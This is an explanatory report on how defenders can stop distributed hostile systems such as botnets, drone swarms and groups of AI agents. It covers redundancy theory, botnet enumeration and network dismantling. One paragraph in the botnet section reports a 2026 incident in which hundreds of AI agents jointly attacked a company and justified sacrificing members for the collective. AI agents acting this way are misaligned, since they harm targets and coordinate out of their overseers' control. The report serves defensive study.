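# Defending against distributed autonomous systems with no single point of failure

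## What it means to have no single point of failure

A single point of failure is a component whose loss stops a whole system. For a program that runs on one server, that component is the server. If a thousand machines each run a working copy of the program, switching off 900 of them still leaves a hundred running. Engineers often build systems this way so that, for example, a telephone network keeps working when part of it breaks. The same property makes a hostile system hard to stop.

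Hostile systems of this kind already exist. Criminals run networks of hijacked computers, armies fly drones in groups, and in 2026 hundreds of AI programs attacked a company. In this report, the defender is whoever is trying to stop such a system, and a unit is one machine, robot or running copy of a program within the system.

### Baran's networks

Much of the theory comes from people who wanted to build systems that nobody could stop. In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, studied how several hundred communications stations could stay in contact after an enemy attack. *On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964) compares ways of connecting them. In a centralised network every station connects to one hub, so destroying the hub cuts off every station. A decentralised network has several hubs, each with its own ring of stations, so it does not always rely on one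 point, but losing a few hubs can still end communication. In a distributed network the stations form a mesh in which each station links to several neighbours and none is a hub.

Baran measured how well a network withstood an attack by the share of stations that survived and could still reach the largest connected group of survivors. Surviving stations cut off from that group counted as lost. He simulated attacks on 324 stations in an 18-by-18 grid, varying each station's chance of being destroyed and the number of links between stations, which he expressed as a redundancy level. Level one is the fewest links that can join all the stations, and level three is three times as many.

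An attack that destroys half the stations cannot leave more than half in contact, however good the network is. Baran was interested in how far communication fell below that limit. At a redundancy level of about three, it hardly fell below it at all, even under very heavy attack, and further links added little. When every station was working, the links could be out of order about half the time with little effect on the network. But the mesh absorbed damage only up to a certain level, then deteriorated quickly. Network theorists now describe this pattern with the percolation threshold, the fraction of units whose removal breaks a network into small disconnected pieces.

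Baran also looked at the problem from the attacker's side. An attacker whose weapons each had an even chance of hitting would need 288 weapons, or nine per link, to have a better than 90% chance of cutting a mesh in two across a line of 32 links. He estimated that the largest surviving group would still hold almost half the original stations, provided they had a hidden alternative command. An attacker who misjudged the links or the number of weapons available would fail.

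A defender against a hostile distributed system is in the same position as the attacker in Baran's work, but Baran's results apply only in part. He assumed an orderly grid, and in his main simulations every station could find any route that still existed, which real networks manage only approximately. His measure also suits stations that only carry messages, since such a station is worthless once it can reach no others. A hijacked computer with a complete program and standing orders may keep doing harm in isolation, so how much a defender gains by cutting links depends on what each unit can do alone.

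### How many units have to survive

People describe quite different designs as having no single point of failure, sometimes wrongly. The hardest to defend against is a set of complete copies, each able to act alone. A computation split across many machines may look similar from outside, but each machine does one part of the work and needs the results of the others. An AI model too large for one computer can run this way, with successive stages of the calculation on different machines. If there are no spares, every machine is a single point of failure, because losing any one of them stops the whole computation. A third design is a group that works as long as enough members survive, such as a set of hijacked computers that must send enough traffic to overwhelm a website.

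Reliability engineers handle all of these with one model. A k-out-of-n system has n units and works while at least k of them work. Complete copies are the case k = 1, and the split computation is the case k = n. Suppose the defender disables each unit with probability u, and success against one unit has no bearing on success against another. The chance that the system still works is then

$$R = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}(1-u)^{j}u^{\,n-j}$$

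which is the standard formula for independent components, as set out by Torrado (2026), in *Quantifying Dependence Effects on k-out-of-n Reliability Relative to the Independent Benchmark*. For each possible number of survivors j, from k upwards, it takes the number of ways to pick which j units survive, multiplies by the probability of each such outcome, and adds up the results.

If a defender has an independent 90% chance of disabling each of 100 units, ten survive on average, and the chance of disabling all of them is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. When each unit can act alone, the defender will almost certainly fail to stop the system. Even a 50% chance of disabling all 100 would require a success rate of about 99.3% per unit.

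If the system needs 50 working units, the same ten survivors are not enough, and the chance that 50 or more survive is below one in 10²³. If it needs all 100, a defender with a success rate of only 1% per unit would still stop it about 63% of the time.

Real systems can mix these designs. For example, a computation could be split into ten parts, with ten machines holding each part. It stops when all ten holders of any one part are gone. Against the same defender, who again leaves an average of ten of the 100 machines running, it has about a 1.4% chance of still working. The defender therefore learns little from counting the machines found or removed without some idea of k.

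### When units fail together

All of this arithmetic assumes that units fail independently. Two years before his simulations appeared, Baran (1962) wrote in *On Distributed Communications Networks* that a planner must choose redundancy so that the disturbance looks roughly independent for each added element. If the planner fully succeeds, reliability can grow exponentially as the number of elements increases steadily. In the example above, each extra copy multiplies the defender's chance of total success by 0.9, so that chance is about 35% with ten copies and close to zero with a hundred.

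However, the units of a hostile system are often very similar. They may run the same software, with the same flaws, or draw power from the same supply. When one such shared cause makes many units fail at once, it is called a common-mode failure.

Nuclear engineers usually call these events "common-cause failures" and have studied them for decades because a reactor's safety depends on duplicate equipment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (2007) defines the event by four conditions: two or more components fail or are defective; they do so close enough in time that the equipment might not perform its task; the failures result from a single shared cause and a mechanism that couples the components; and the failures fall within the boundary that analysts have drawn around the component. Its records begin in 1980. Risk assessments of commercial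 nuclear plants have generally concluded that these failures contribute significantly to safety systems being unavailable.

A small shared risk can cancel most of the benefit of redundancy. The engineering lecture notes *Common Cause Failures* (2005) give an example with ten components that each fail with probability 0.01. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 10⁻²⁰. Adding a one-in-10,000 event that disables all ten together raises that chance by sixteen orders of magnitude, to about 10⁻⁴. Nearly all the risk then comes from the shared cause, so an eleventh component would barely reduce the total.

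Redundant units can share a flaw that disables all of them, which is a problem for a reactor's designers but helps a defender. Against 100 standalone copies, raising the success rate against each copy from 90% to 95% might be very expensive, and it lifts the chance of disabling them all from 0.003% to about 0.6%. A 5% chance of finding one flaw that disables every copy lifts it to 5%.

The lecture notes also rate how easily planners can foresee different shared causes of failure. Loss of electrical power is easy to anticipate, and easy to guard against in a system designed for it. A design flaw common to all components is very hard to anticipate or guard against. This seems likely to hold for hostile systems too, in which case their operators will more often have prepared for a power cut than for an undiscovered fault in their own code.

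Shared failure does not always favour the defender, though. The table compares two attacks on 100 units. In both attacks, each unit has a 90% chance of being disabled, so ten survive on average. In one, the units fail independently, and in the other, a single event disables either all of them or none.

| Units the system needs | Chance it survives if units fail independently | Chance it survives if all units share one fate |
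|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.997% | 10% |
| 10 | about 55% | 10% |
| 50 | below 1 in 10²³ | 10% |
| 100 | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 10% |

The shared event is far better for the defender against complete copies, but worse against a group that needs 50 members. Hitting that group's units separately was all but certain to work, while the single event leaves a 10% chance that the whole group survives intact. Torrado proved in general that, for a given chance of losing each component, dependence between components does not change the average number of survivors, and it cannot raise the odds of survival for every value of k or lower them for every value of k. A defender deciding whether to rely entirely on one shared flaw again needs some idea of how many units the system can lose and still work.

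### How the defender's task changes

When an attacking system runs as complete copies on many machines, seizing one machine may yield useful evidence but does not end the attack. Baran wanted to make an enemy "pay the price of destroying n of n stations", and a defender facing complete copies likewise has to disable every one or find something they share.

Partial success may also achieve little. Consider a system that needs 50 of its 100 units. If the defender disables each unit with probability 0.4, the system still works about 98% of the time. At 0.6, that falls to about 3%. Most of the benefit comes between these two probabilities, so a defender who runs out of money just before reaching that range gains little. In other systems, partial success helps more. A botnet that loses half its machines may send roughly half as much spam.

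Units that survive an attack can adapt, which a broken server cannot do. Baran's simulations show how much this helps. In one version, each pair of stations had three separate routes chosen in advance, and communication dropped markedly when stations or links were even slightly unreliable. In the other, stations could look for any route that still existed, and the network held up far better because it chose routes after the damage. Some hostile systems can also multiply, so the defender has to beat their replacement rate, the number of new units each existing unit adds in a given time.

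The defender rarely sees the whole system, so the number n in the formula is usually a guess. A unit that has gone quiet may be disabled, switched off for the night or waiting. This uncertainty wastes effort. Baran described a raid of 2,000 weapons on 1,000 stations in two equal waves, where each weapon has an even chance of destroying its target. The first wave destroys about 500 stations. The second destroys only about 250, because half its weapons land on stations that are already gone.

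### Botnets, robot swarms and groups of AI agents

A botnet is a set of hijacked computers or other devices that follow an operator's commands, for example to send spam, crack passwords or flood a website with traffic. Wang, Aslam and Zou explain in *Peer-to-Peer Botnets* that older botnets took orders from a central server, so shutting down the server left every machine without a controller. Operators responded with peer-to-peer botnets, in which the machines pass commands among themselves and losing some of them does not interrupt communication. Even a peer-to-peer botnet can have a weak point, because each newly hijacked machine has to find the others. If it relies on a built-in list of contacts, defenders who obtain the list may be able to stop the botnet from growing.

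A robot swarm is a group of robots or drones whose joint behaviour comes from each member following local rules, such as keeping a set distance from its neighbours, so no member has to direct the rest. Many formations that look like swarms are controlled by one ground station or one lead aircraft, which is a single point of failure. Unlike software, robots cannot copy themselves over a network, so somebody has to build each replacement and bring it to the site. But a defender has to reach each robot physically or by radio, often within minutes.

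An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Many agents can run at once and divide up the work. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, about 700 of OpenAI's agents did this when they joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reported that the agents justified the "sacrifice" of individual members for the sake of the collective. How hard such a group is to stop depends largely on where the model runs. If every agent calls a model on one company's computers, the company can cut them all off at once. If each agent's machine holds its own copy of the model, the defender has to stop each machine separately.

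## Mapping the system and finding what all its units share

A defender usually starts with a handful of captured or reported units and has to work out how many more there are. The defender also needs to look early for shared dependencies, things many or all of the units need, such as a signing key or a hosting company. If there are tens of thousands of units, taking away something they all need may be the only practical way to stop them.

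Much of the published work on counting hostile units concerns botnets, and several research teams measured one called Storm. It began spreading by email around the start of 2007, and its operators used it to send spam and flood websites with traffic. Storm's units at first found each other through Overnet, a file-sharing network that ordinary people also used. From October 2007, new versions encrypted their messages, which in effect gave them a network of their own.

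### Crawling and sensors

A crawler is a program that requests a known unit's contact list, then the list of each unit on it, and so on until no new units appear. The first addresses come from a captured copy of the hostile program. *Measurements and Mitigation of Peer-to-Peer-based Botnets* (Holz, Steiner and colleagues, 2008) describes a crawler that sent 16 requests to every machine it found, each for a different part of that machine's contact list, and covered the whole network in 20 to 40 seconds. Units come and go, so a slow crawl mixes together units that were never online at the same time.

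Crawlers have trouble reaching units behind firewalls, which block connections from outside, and behind routers that share one internet address among several machines. Both normally let the machines behind them start connections, so a defender can find these units with a sensor, a machine that poses as a unit and records which machines contact it.

In *Towards Complete Node Enumeration in a Peer-to-Peer Botnet*, Kang, Chan-Tin and colleagues ran sensors on the Storm botnet to find out how many units a crawler could not have contacted. Whenever a unit contacted a sensor, they sent back two messages, one from the sensor and one from an address the unit had never dealt with. An open machine answered both, while one behind a firewall or shared router answered only the sensor. If neither message drew a reply, the unit had perhaps gone offline or somebody had forged its address. About 40% of the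 units were behind a firewall or shared router. Crawlers can miss far more in other botnets. On one of the eleven that Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues surveyed in *SoK* (2013), a crawler found less than 3% of the addresses that a sensor recorded.

Sensors have gaps too, since they only detect units that contact them. When Kang's team compared the two methods, units found only by the crawler had stayed online for close to zero minutes on average, against 19 minutes for those found only by the sensors. The short-lived units had not yet searched for orders, so the team did not yet count them as members. A crawl also records which units list which others, which a defender needs to know to split the network.

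### How big was Storm?

Estimates of Storm's size varied widely. Damballa, a security company, counted 230,000 active machines in 24 hours, according to Dark Reading's *What makes three of today's largest botnets tick, what they're after*. Kanich, Levchenko and colleagues concluded in *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem* (2008) that the real number was probably below 40,000, and showed how the same day's traffic could yield figures many times higher.

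| What the researchers counted | Period | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses on Overnet, including ordinary users | October 2007 | 1,777,886 | Holz and colleagues |
| Identifiers on Overnet, including ordinary users | October 2007 | 426,511 | Holz and colleagues |
| Machines online at once on Storm's own network | December 2007 to February 2008 | 5,000–40,000 | Holz and colleagues |
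| Identifiers | One typical day | over 900,000 | Kanich and colleagues |
| Internet addresses | One typical day | over 300,000 | Kanich and colleagues |
| Units that were really active | One typical day | probably under 40,000 | Kanich and colleagues |

Address changes explain part of the spread. Internet providers often assign a customer an address for a day or less, so one machine can appear under several addresses. A shared router makes many machines look like one. Böck (2024) gives the example of a log with six addresses, which may come from fewer than six units. His proposed correction accounts for how long customers keep the same address. The October 2007 data had about four addresses for every identifier.

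Counting identifiers, the long numbers that units generate to label themselves, can also mislead. A flaw in Storm's program limited it to 32,767 different identifiers, so at least 96% of the 900,000 in the daily count came from something other than Storm. The flaw also led to undercounting, because several units could end up with the same identifier.

Much of the excess came from people studying or attacking Storm. On one day in April 2008, Kanich and colleagues listed seven outside groups on Storm's network, in places from Sweden to Iran, including one in Germany that flooded it with thousands of fake addresses. Their own crawler used a new random identifier for each message, so over time it would have looked like millions of units. Holz's team had to filter out experiments by several institutions, including the University of California, San Diego, where Kanich's team worked.

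Kanich's team got a count below 40,000 by messaging each machine about every 30 seconds and counting it as active only if it responded correctly to several kinds of message. At one point in February 2008, their crawler had 290,262 machines on record. Only 38,630 were active, and it had ruled out about 218,000 within the previous two hours.

Even this careful count depended on how the crawler worked. In January 2008, to reach more machines behind firewalls, the team made the crawler answer queries, which kept firewalls open to it, and positioned it close to identifiers that many units were searching for. The active count rose from 22,833 the day before the changes to 37,472 the day after, though Storm itself probably had not grown nearly that much in two days.

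It was also hard to tell Storm's units from ordinary file-sharers. Before the team discovered the flaw in the identifiers, they had tried two rules for recognising Storm by what machines published or searched for. They later checked both rules against a day of Overnet traffic in which 35% of the machines were infected. One rule labelled 94% of the machines as Storm, and the other found only one unit.

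### Estimating the units nobody has seen

Two incomplete counts can together give an estimate of what both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. They catch and mark M animals, release them, and later catch n animals, of which m already have marks. *On the Versatility of Capture-Recapture Modeling* gives the usual formula for the whole population, the Lincoln–Petersen estimator:

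$$\hat{N} = \frac{nM}{m}$$

Suppose a defender sees 400 units on Monday and 500 on Tuesday, and 100 of them appear on both days, so a fifth of Tuesday's units were already known. If Tuesday's units are typical of the whole system, Monday's 400 were also a fifth of the system, and the total is 400 × 500 / 100 = 2,000. The defender has seen 800 different units, which leaves an estimated 1,200 unseen.

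The method works only if no units join or leave between the two counts, the observer sees the units directly, and every unit is equally likely to be seen. Weaver (2010) points out in *Hierarchical Models for Indirect Observation in Botnet Population Estimation* that internet populations often break these assumptions.

Units that hide make the estimate too low. If another 1,000 units never contact anything the defender is watching, the counts for both days stay the same, and the estimate is still 2,000 when the true total is 3,000. Partial hiding has a similar effect. If half of 2,000 units have a 40% chance of being seen on any given day and the other half have a 5% chance, the defender would see about 450 a day, about 162 of them on both days, and would estimate a total of roughly 1,250. The more visible half keeps reappearing, which makes it look as though few units are left to find.

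Other failures push the estimate up. If half of the 100 repeat units had changed address overnight, the defender would mistake them for new ones, count only 50 repeats and estimate 4,000. Units that avoid a sensor after meeting it once also raise the estimate, as do new infections that replace cleaned machines.

Every unit runs the same code, so Weaver proposed getting around the address problem by looking at behaviour. He tested this on Conficker-C, a botnet program from March 2009 whose units look for each other by trying random internet addresses. His data came from a monitored network covering about 0.15% of all addresses. In a controlled test by other researchers, one infected machine settled at about 200 attempts every five minutes, or 2,400 an hour. At that rate, the monitored network should receive about 3.6 attempts an hour from each machine.

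If attempts arrive at random, the chance of seeing none from a given machine in an hour is e^(−3.6), or about 3%. An address that sends ten times the usual number may well have ten infected machines behind it, although a single machine can also speed up for a while after a restart. The approach depends on units that keep sending traffic, because the defender can't model a unit that sends nothing.

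### Looking for shared dependencies

To learn how units might fail together, the defender has to take a captured unit apart, run it under observation, and find out what it uses to join the others, receive orders and keep working. Counting the units provides little of this information.

Analysts can start with the start-up contact list. Wang, Wu and colleagues explain in *Analysis of Peer-to-Peer Botnet Attacks and Defenses* that some programs carry the list themselves, while others carry only the location of a shared list on the web. Analysts can extract either from a captured copy of the program. Losing the list stops the system from growing, but units already in contact stay connected. Some systems can work without a start-up list. A Conficker-C machine keeps up to 2,048 contacts, and if it loses them, it scans the internet to build a new list.

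Some dependencies only show up when analysts run the program. Storm's units received orders through 32 meeting points a day, which the program calculated from the date and a random number. Holz and colleagues found these without the formula by repeatedly running a copy in a closed environment, noting which meeting point it looked for, and wiping the machine. By setting the clock forward, they could collect the meeting points for future days too. Because the meeting points depended on the date, Storm needed accurate clocks, which it maintained with a standard internet time service. Losing that service would have taken a while to affect Storm, because units also searched the previous day's and next day's meeting points.

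An update-signing key lets units check that an order or a new version of the program comes from the operator. The operator keeps a private key that makes signatures, and each unit carries a public key that can only check them. Nugache, a botnet that appeared in 2006, protected its commands this way with a 4,096-bit key, as Rossow and colleagues note. Storm had no such protection at its meeting points, where any machine could post. Analysts can find the public key in any copy of the program, but they would probably have to seize the operator's computers to get the private one. A defender who obtains the private key can give the units orders, while if the operator loses it, the units carry on with their last orders and nobody can update them.

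Many programs also have fallback domain names, a series of website addresses that they calculate and try in turn. Some calculate them from the date, and others from topics trending on Twitter. Once analysts have extracted the calculation, they can list the date-based names in advance and register or block them, but they can't predict the names based on trending topics. Losing the fallback names has no visible effect while the main channel works. If a defender cuts the main channel without having found them, the units may reconnect a few days later.

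Hosting companies are easier to identify, because public records show which organisation holds each block of internet addresses. If many units run on servers rented from one company, that company can switch them all off. This would have worked poorly against Storm, because its units were in more than 200 countries and many were presumably home and office computers. A group of AI agents that rents its machines could be much more concentrated.

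The software that all units share may be the most valuable dependency and the hardest to exploit. Analysts look for flaws in it by reverse engineering the program. Kanich's team found the fault in Storm's identifiers this way, and the fault made units recognizable wherever they appeared, though it didn't disable them. A flaw that crashed the program could cause a common-mode failure, in which all the units fail for the same reason.

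However, a flaw found in some units might not exist in all of them, because they may run different versions of the software. Each copy of Storm used 32 meeting points a day, but Holz's team saw about 1,000 in use, which suggests that around 30 versions were running. When Storm started encrypting its messages, machines with the older software could not follow, and nearly 5,000 of them were still running months later.

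For drones, the list includes radio and satellite navigation. A defender can listen across the radio bands while the drones are flying and examine the receivers in any that crash. Some radios make listening difficult by hopping between channels. Takashita (2026) explains in *Reachability, Not Observation* that a listener who does not know the hopping sequence hears only a fraction of the signal, one divided by the number of channels, and that a jammer trying to follow the signal has to react before the next hop. Without radio, drones may lose contact with each other and their operator but still fly a stored route. Without satellite navigation, a drone with no other way to fix its position will drift, while one that steers by camera may be barely affected.

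Every unit needs power, but the units seldom all share one supply. A defender who knows where the units are can find out which grid, generator or charging vehicle serves them. Cutting that supply would stop servers once their backup power ran out and ground drones as their batteries emptied. The hostile program would remain on the computers, though, and could resume when the power returned.

Finally, the operator needs money. Holz and colleagues presumed that Storm's operators rented the botnet to spammers, sent spam for them, or ran their own online pharmacy. Investigators can look for this income by following payments for whatever the spam advertises. Cutting it off could make it harder to pay for servers and new infections and give a criminal less reason to continue, but it would not stop units already running. It would also do little against an operator who is not seeking profit.

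### How hard is Bitcoin to break?

Bitcoin is a digital currency run by thousands of computers, called nodes, that check transactions and pass them on without a central server. It has operated continuously since 2009, and people often cite it as proof that decentralised systems are hard to break. Its nodes still depend on physical equipment, including the undersea cables that carry internet traffic between countries.

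Wu and Neumueller (2026), in *Bitcoin Under Stress*, measured how much of that equipment the network can lose. They combined more than eight million observations of nodes from 2014 to 2025 with data on 658 undersea cables. They also collected 385 reports of cable faults and were able to match 68 separate incidents to independent signs of an internet outage.

Wu and Neumueller's model has 225 countries, with 354 undersea links and 325 land borders. The simulation removes some of the undersea links, finds which countries have lost contact with the main group, and counts every node in those countries as lost. It then checks whether the remaining nodes can still reach each other through their internet providers. The threshold is the share of cables that must be removed before more than 10% of nodes lose contact. For random failures, they ran 1,000 trials at each level of damage.

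| What the simulation removed | Share removed at the threshold |
|---|---|
| Cables at random | 72–92%, depending on the year |
| The best-connected cables | 45% |
| The cables that lie on the most routes between countries | 20% |
| The five hosting and internet companies with the most nodes | 5% of routing capacity |

Random failures had to remove most of the cables before they mattered. The threshold was lowest in 2021, at 72% of cables, and was 78% in 2025. It marks less severe damage than the percolation threshold, at which a network breaks into small pieces. Even with 98% of cables gone, the simulated network lost only about 46% of its nodes, partly because the model never cuts connections over land.

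An attacker who chooses the right cables needs to cut about a quarter as many as would have to fail at random. The network's reliance on a few companies is a more striking weakness. Hetzner, OVH, Comcast, Amazon and Google Cloud together accounted for only 5% of routing capacity, but losing them was enough to cross the threshold. Wu and Neumueller describe targeted attacks as an order of magnitude more effective than random ones, but that comparison relies on the 5% figure, which is a share of routing capacity. If only cables are counted, targeted attacks are about four times as effective.

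Real faults fit the random case. In 87% of the incidents, the number of nodes changed by less than 5%. The largest incident happened off Côte d'Ivoire in March 2024, when seven or eight cables failed at once and disrupted 13 African countries. The affected region had only five to seven Bitcoin nodes, and the worldwide count fell by 2.5%, which was within its normal range. This incident shows that small accidents do little harm, but it took out only 1–2% of the world's cables, so the predictions for heavy damage remain untested.

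Bitcoin's nodes pose the same counting problem as Storm's units. The data come from a crawler that reaches only nodes that accept connections, about 40% of the estimated total. By 2025, 64% of the nodes it reached were using Tor, which hides a computer's location by relaying its traffic. Wu and Neumueller tried several assumptions about where those nodes might be. If all of them were in Tonga, which has a single cable in the model, the 2025 threshold for random cable failures would drop from 78% to 12%. More plausible guesses gave 68–70%. Modeling the Tor relays, which are mostly in well-connected European countries, raised it to 86%.

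Tor matters even more for the result about hosting companies. Wu and Neumueller argue that losing every visible node would still leave the Tor majority running. That holds if the Tor nodes are hosted elsewhere, but if many of them run on servers from the same five companies, a shutdown would take them offline too. Tor makes it very hard to check where they are hosted.

So Bitcoin supports the claim for accidental failures, but much less for targeted attacks. But crossing the 10% threshold would only slow the network, and a defender would have to go much further to stop a hostile system built the same way. The system might also change in the meantime. The share of Bitcoin's visible nodes using Tor rose from about 2% in 2019 to 64% without any central authority organising the move. The rise coincided with several government crackdowns, including China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining.

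### Links that do not exist yet

A map of which units communicate can mislead a defender even when every link on it is correct, because units may be able to form links nobody has seen. Takashita gives an example with four machines, numbered 0 to 3, where the defender wants to keep 0 and 1 apart from 2 and 3. At even-numbered moments, 0 is linked to 1 and 2 to 3. At odd-numbered moments, 0 is linked to 2 and 1 to 3. A defender who looks at an even moment sees no link between the two pairs and so blocks nothing. A message can then go from 0 to 1, and at the next moment from 1 to 3.

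The gap grows with the size of the system. Takashita simulated 16,384 machines whose links rotate through 14 patterns, plus a ring of permanent links. In 13 of the patterns, a defender trying to separate two halves of the network sees only two links between them. The remaining pattern adds 8,192 more, so separating the halves permanently means blocking 8,194 links. Watching seven patterns in a row gives the defender a 50% chance of seeing the one with the extra links. A defender who knows the rotation exactly can block an average of about 587 links at a time instead, but if the defender's clock is off by one step, everything gets through.

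Takashita designed this network himself, and a single snapshot misses much less in ordinary networks. When he studied the links between the large networks that make up the internet, he found 1.5 to 2 times as many crossing links over two years as in a single snapshot, after allowing for growth. But someone could build a hostile system with a gap as large as the one in his designed network, and some data centres already rotate their optical links on a fixed schedule for ordinary engineering reasons.

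If a hostile system's units can wait until the defender stops watching before they open a new link, blocking the links already seen gives no protection. The defender has to work out which links each unit is able to open. Takashita tried this on a trading program in which he had planted eight forbidden routes. A check that traced every path the code allowed found all eight, while the program's previous safeguard, a list of banned text, found two.

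Mapping a botnet means studying the program as well as its traffic. A complete crawl of Conficker-C would show at most 2,048 contacts for each machine. If a defender cut all those links, each machine would go back to scanning the internet for others and soon form new links.

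## Choosing which units to remove

A defender with even an incomplete map of the links can choose which units to remove first. In some networks, removing a few percent of the units cuts most of the others off from one another, while other networks require removing about half, even with the best choice of units. The share depends mainly on how many links each unit has, which network theorists call its degree. A unit with a far higher degree than most is called a hub.

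The percolation threshold, the point at which a network breaks into small pieces, also depends on how the defender picks which units to remove. A network can survive the random loss of nearly all its units but fall apart when it loses a few hubs.

### Random failure and targeted attack

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two simulated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, so each node had four links on average. In the first, a random network, every pair of nodes had the same chance of being linked, and most nodes had roughly four links. The second grew one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. This produces a scale-free network, in which most nodes have few links and a few hubs have many.

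They then removed nodes, either at random or starting with the best connected, and measured the average distance in steps between two nodes and the size of the largest connected group. In the scale-free network, removing 5% of the nodes at random had no effect on the average distance, because most nodes have few links and a random loss rarely hits a hub. Removing the best-connected 5% doubled the average distance, and the network broke up when about 18% had been removed in this order.

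Real networks were even more fragile. On a map of the 6,209 networks that then made up the internet, removing up to 2.5% at random left the distances between them unchanged, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled those distances, and removing about 3% broke the internet up. A sample of 325,729 web pages broke up after about 6.7% of them, starting with the best-connected, were removed.

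### The threshold for random removal

Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, worked out how many random losses a network can take. Their result follows from what happens when somebody picks a link at random and follows it to the unit at its end. A unit with 100 links is 100 times as likely to turn up this way as a unit with one, so the units at the ends of links have more links than average. Their mean degree is the mean squared degree divided by the mean degree:

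$$\kappa = \frac{\langle k^2 \rangle}{\langle k \rangle}$$

One of those links is the one just followed, which leaves κ − 1 leading onward. If a defender has removed a fraction f of the units at random, an average of (κ − 1)(1 − f) of the onward links still lead to a surviving unit. When that number is above one, each step reaches more units than the last, and a large connected group exists. When it is below one, the chain soon dies out. The threshold is the point where it equals one:

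$$f = 1 - \frac{1}{\kappa - 1}$$

The formula assumes a very large network with few short loops, where links are random once each unit's degree is fixed, so hubs link to other hubs only as often as expected by chance. It also assumes that surviving units make no new links.

In a random network with a mean degree of 4, the variance of the degree is also 4, so the mean squared degree is 4² + 4 = 20. κ is therefore 20/4 = 5, and the network breaks up when 75% of its units have been removed at random. In a preprint, Albert and colleagues reported a much lower threshold of about 28% for their random network, under both random removal and targeted attack. Their figure for random removal is hard to reconcile with the formula, which agrees with an older exact result for random networks.

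Hubs raise the threshold for random removal even when the mean degree stays the same. Suppose 990,000 units have two links each and 10,000 hubs have 200 each. The mean degree is still about 4, but κ is about 101, so random removal has to reach 99% of the units. A defender who can identify the hubs needs to remove only those 10,000, or 1% of the units. About half of the other units' links led to hubs, so removing the hubs leaves mostly chains of a few units.

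Now suppose every unit has exactly 50 contacts. The mean squared degree is 2,500, κ is 50, and the threshold is 1 − 1/49, or about 98%. This network is nearly as resistant to random losses as the one with hubs, and it has no hubs to target.

Choosing carefully which units to remove achieves little against a random network in which every unit has 50 links. A network of a million such units has 25 million links. To break it into small pieces, the defender has to remove nearly all of these links, because small pieces of a large random network contain almost no loops, and a piece without loops has fewer links than units. Removing a unit removes at most 50 links, so the defender must remove at least about 490,000 units, or 49%. The real minimum is higher because many of the removed units would be linked to one another.

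Cohen and colleagues applied their formula to the internet, where the number of nodes with k links falls roughly as k to the power of −2.5. In networks like this, the hubs get bigger as the network grows, and κ grows with them. They put the internet's threshold for random removal above 99%. *Network robustness and fragility*, which limited the size of the hubs, put the threshold of a similar network above 80%. These figures overstate how strong such networks are in practice, because the connected group shrinks long before it disappears. A hostile system that needs half its original units in contact with one another would fail well before removals reached the threshold.

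### Finding the smallest set

The defender wants to find the smallest set of units whose joint removal breaks the network, a search researchers call network dismantling. Targeting the highest-degree units is a sensible first attempt, but it can waste effort if these hubs mostly link to one another, because removing the second and third may then add little to removing the first.

Trying every set is infeasible because there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 units from 1,000. No known shortcut works reliably either. The problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for solving every case would also lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one.

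Braunstein, Dall'Asta and colleagues (2016), in *Network dismantling*, proved that finding the fewest units to remove is hard by comparing it with vertex cover, a well-known hard problem that asks for the fewest units that between them touch every link. If the defender wants every surviving unit isolated, the two problems are identical. For larger pieces, they attached just enough extra units to each original unit that any two original units still linked to each other would form a piece that is too big. Dismantling this enlarged network therefore also means touching every original link. Planning which links to cut is much easier than planning which units to remove.

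A proof of this kind concerns the worst cases, so approximate methods may still do well on the networks a defender actually meets. Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, proposed one called collective influence. It scores each unit i by its own degree and the degrees of the units exactly ℓ steps away:

$$\mathrm{CI}_\ell(i) = (k_i - 1)\sum_{j \in \partial \mathrm{Ball}(i,\ell)} (k_j - 1)$$

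Here k is a unit's degree, and the sum runs over all units at distance ℓ. With ℓ = 1, a unit with ten neighbours that have two links each scores 9 × 10 = 90, while a unit with only four neighbours that have 20 links each scores 3 × 76 = 228. The program removes the unit with the highest score, lowers the degree of each of its neighbours by one, recalculates the scores and repeats until no large group remains.

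The score comes from the same reasoning as the threshold formula. Morone and Makse looked at how the number of routes leading outward through the network without doubling back multiplies with each step. A large connected group can survive only if the multiplying factor is above one, so they looked for the removals that lower it fastest.

Collective influence broke up a network of Twitter users with a number of removals that still left 30–70% of the network in one group when simpler rankings, such as degree, were used. Those rankings needed about 50% more removals to finish. Many well-connected users were poor targets because their contacts were well connected to each other. On a network of phone calls among 14 million people in Mexico, collective influence also needed fewer removals than the other methods that could handle a network of that size.

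### Later methods

Braunstein and colleagues soon improved on this with a three-stage method. The first stage looks for the fewest units whose removal destroys all the loops, which leaves a set of trees (networks without loops). The second stage breaks up the trees. This is easy, because removing one unit in 101 is always enough to leave pieces of at most 100. The last stage puts back any removed units it can without making a piece too large.

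On a part of the Twitter network with 532,000 users, this method removed 3.4% of users to leave no connected group larger than 1,000, while collective influence removed 5.6%. Much of the improvement came from the method's last stage. Adding that stage to collective influence cut the number of removals by 32%, which would lower its percentage to about 3.8%.

They also estimated the smallest possible set for large random networks. The table compares it with the threshold for random removal, which in these networks is 1 − 1/(mean degree).

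| Mean degree | Removed at random | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 1.3% |
| 2.5 | 60% | 9.1% |
| 3.5 | 71% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 80% | 27.9% |

Choosing units well greatly reduces the number that must be removed, even without large hubs, but the advantage shrinks as units have more links. When units have 2.5 links on average, random removal takes between six and seven times as many units as the best choice, and with an average of 5 links it takes about three times as many. In the network where every unit has 50 contacts, it takes at most twice as many.

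Morone and Makse argued that some units with few links are important targets because they sit among hubs. Braunstein and colleagues disputed this. In a random network with an average of six links per unit, they barred their program from removing any unit with fewer than five links, and it needed only about 50 (0.2%) more removals. They concluded that the program can remove other units in place of any particular unit with few links.

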